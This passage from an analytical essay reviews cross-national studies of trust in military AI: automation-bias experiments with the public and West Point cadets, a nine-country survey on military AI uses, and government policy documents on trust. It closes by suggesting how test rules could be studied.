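Meanwhile, other armies are buying the system. On 27 November Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access to Maven (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*). Poland is not at war, though it borders Ukraine and has good reason to fear Russia. Its officials may have seen the American findings on Minab in private, but they had no published report before they signed.

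## Do people in different countries trust military AI differently?

Polish officials presumably trusted Maven enough to buy it, but the contract doesn't show what they believe. If a national tradition shapes how a state tests and uses AI, it must do so by influencing people who grew up with it, such as officers, officials and voters. Researchers have begun to study some of these people, mostly members of the public, in several countries at once.

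Researchers can measure trust by asking people how much they trust AI, or by giving them a task, letting an AI system advise them, and recording whether they take the advice. The two methods can give different results. An officer who says he distrusts AI may still accept its suggestion when he has seven seconds to decide, and one who admires the technology may overrule it when he is sure of what he saw. A task is closer than a survey to the work of choosing targets, although volunteers' mistakes have no lethal consequences. Taking the advice is automation bias only if the person had good reason to reject it.

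### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by checking the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds, with 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in the easier rounds and 7 seconds in the harder ones, where one feature was completely hidden.

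In most rounds, respondents then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot check it. This pattern resembles the cycle of trust that Horowitz later described for whole armies. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned, and few respondents were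 near the top of the scale. Switching also includes cases where good advice corrected a mistake.

Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch, and the effect was concentrated among those who already trusted AI in general. A ministry that publishes good test results may therefore mostly persuade people who already trust AI.

Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country but did not publish results for each one, so their article cannot show whether Russians followed the algorithm more often than Swedes. It does allow a rough upper limit on how much countries differed. Their model of responses to AI advice, which includes country, age, education, difficulty and several other factors, accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in who switched. Even if country accounted for all of that, the standard deviation of the national switching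 rates would be only about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.015 × 0.23 × 0.77). People in one country could still switch in 18% of rounds and people in another in 28%, a difference that would matter to an army, but nationality would be a poor guide to what a person did in any one round.

### The cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

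| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

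The two groups said they trusted AI about equally, but when the AI gave wrong advice, it misled the cadets an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18% of the time, after adjustment for other differences. The cadets also responded to the description of the testing, which the public in this comparison practically ignored. If serving officers respond the same way, telling operators how thoroughly a system was tested could help them rely on it to the right degree.

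In the summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of rounds and the public in 23%, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. Cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public in both sets of figures.

The finding that both groups rejected correct advice equally often is also doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they counted 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (about 520 and 1,580). If they included all of these, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting the advice. The figures of about 45% would then greatly overstate how often people rejected good advice. This problem would affect the result for wrong advice less, because people were counted as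 misled only if they changed their answer.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. The public could barely tell the aircraft apart, getting 52% right in practice, so they had some reason to take advice, but the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed much since, but this is hard to believe of students. The cadets were also volunteers, all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for country.

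Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military education caused the difference. Comparing the cadets with young Americans alone would remove most of the effect of nationality, but only about 78 of the 702 people were American if the sample was spread evenly over the nine countries. Comparing the cadets with those from a more centralised army could show whether a tradition of mission command matters.

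Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier surveys of American cadets and officers, who trusted AI a fair amount but were conservative about how to use it. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt have surveyed trainee officers in Australia. Published surveys of serving officers in China, Russia, India or Europe are hard to find and may not exist, though armed forces may have run their own without releasing the results. The Chinese military writers who worry that officers will trust AI too much or too little are giving their opinions and have not measured officers' trust.

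### Support for six military uses

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine places: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so nearly all of it came before the war with Iran. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7:

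- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting options for attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

The last use was the least popular everywhere, but only in Britain did its average (3.89) fall below 4, the middle of the scale.

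General attitudes to AI best predicted support for its military use. Each additional point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for each additional point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force. People who worried about AI's risks were slightly more supportive, possibly because they did not want only an enemy to have such a powerful technology. Jungherr and colleagues asked all the questions at the same time, so they cannot tell which attitudes cause which.

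Moral objections to machines that kill had almost no relation to overall support, though they predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. Even for that system, people's judgments did not closely follow their principles. Spaniards agreed strongly, at 6.09 out of 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Yet they gave the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention an average of 4.87, so a government could quote either answer as Spanish public opinion. Perhaps respondents were reassured because the question called it a defence system, or imagined it destroying vehicles rather than people.

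### Different averages, similar people

Suppose five people in one country rate a weapon 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and five in another rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 4 and 5, so the second country is more favourable on average. The variance within each country is 2, and the variance between the two averages is 0.25. Nationality therefore accounts for 11% of the total variation (0.25 divided by 2.25), and the other 89% is between people in the same country.

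In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in support. Average support ranged from 4.61 in Britain to 5.39 in China. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen British respondent would still be more supportive than a randomly chosen Chinese one about a third of the time.

Attitudes to AI explain much more of this gap than attitudes to force. The Chinese respondents rated AI's benefits 0.87 points higher than the British did, which at 0.45 per point accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.78-point gap. They were only 0.33 points more hawkish, which accounts for about 0.06. Optimism about AI may well be cultural too, but hawkishness is the closest of these measures to strategic culture because it concerns when a country should use force.

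Across all nine places, adjusting for individual attitudes, age, education and gender removed about half of the variation between countries, leaving nationality to account for roughly 2.5% of the original total variation. But a national tradition may be what made people hawkish in the first place, in which case adjusting for their attitudes removes part of nationality's effect. The unadjusted 5% is therefore the better estimate of how much nationality could matter.

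Even 5% can matter politically, because a small shift in the average can turn a minority into a majority. Defenders of the theory can also say that strategic culture belongs to the officers and officials who make policy, not to the public. If so, public surveys are equally weak evidence for or against the theory.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. The relationship was about as strong in distant Spain as in Finland, which has a long border with Russia, so it may not simply be a response to danger.

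### Translation, sampling and silence

Some of the 5% may come from the questionnaire. The researchers wrote it in German, and translators produced an English version and then used that to produce the others. In German and English, one item is that military force is "never" justified. In the version used in mainland China, it is roughly that using force is unreasonable. This is easier to agree with, so it could make Chinese respondents look less hawkish than they are. Another item is about whether AI helps parties communicate with voters, which is a strange question in a country without competitive national elections.

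People in different countries may also use a seven-point scale differently. Statistical checks suggested the overall scale was good enough to compare what predicts support in each country, but not to compare national averages precisely. The share of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. French respondents may have been less sure of their views, or more willing to say so. Some people in China may also hesitate to tell a survey company that their military is doing something inappropriate.

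Neither nine-country sample represents the full population of every country surveyed. In China and Russia, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed only urban adults, and Jungherr and colleagues surveyed internet users who had joined an online panel. Neither study included India, Israel or Ukraine, so there is no comparable evidence for the last two, which are among the countries that have used military AI the most.

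### What governments write about trust

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, analysed how 31 American, Chinese and EU policy documents from 2015 to 2023 discuss trust. They found that all three governments describe AI as a useful tool whose risks people can manage, and present trust largely as something that good design can produce.

Countries differ more on how to build trust in military AI. Chinese documents concentrate on technical flaws that make systems fragile or unpredictable. American documents emphasise testing and systems that can explain their decisions to operators, and they more strongly support treating AI as a teammate. The EU puts the most weight on human oversight, including the ability to override a system.

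These differences fit familiar ideas about the three powers but do not match public opinion very well. EU documents stress human control the most, yet Spaniards and Italians were more accepting of the fully autonomous system than Americans (4.87 and 4.65, against 4.31). Germans and Finns were slightly less accepting. The comparison is loose because only six of the 31 documents deal specifically with military AI, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems.

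Schmid and colleagues looked for common ground that earlier comparisons had neglected, and general agreement is easy to find. Almost any government that wants to use AI will write that it is beneficial and that its risks are manageable. Such documents are evidence of declared culture, but a government can write about trustworthy AI without employing enough people to test it.

### From a survey to a test rule

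None of these studies measured how much testing people think a weapon should have. A person's support for AI that picks targets for air strikes doesn't show whether they want it tested for a week or for five years. Public opinion can also affect a test rule only through legislators, ministers and budgets, and most voters have never heard of the rule.

A better survey would question the people who write and apply the rules. Researchers could ask officers and test officials in several countries whether they would field a system now, after 300 trials without a failure, or wait a year for 3,000 trials. By varying the threat and the harm a failure would cause, they could see whether nationality still predicted the choice when the circumstances were the same. They would need permission from the armed forces, which would probably be hardest to get in China and Russia.
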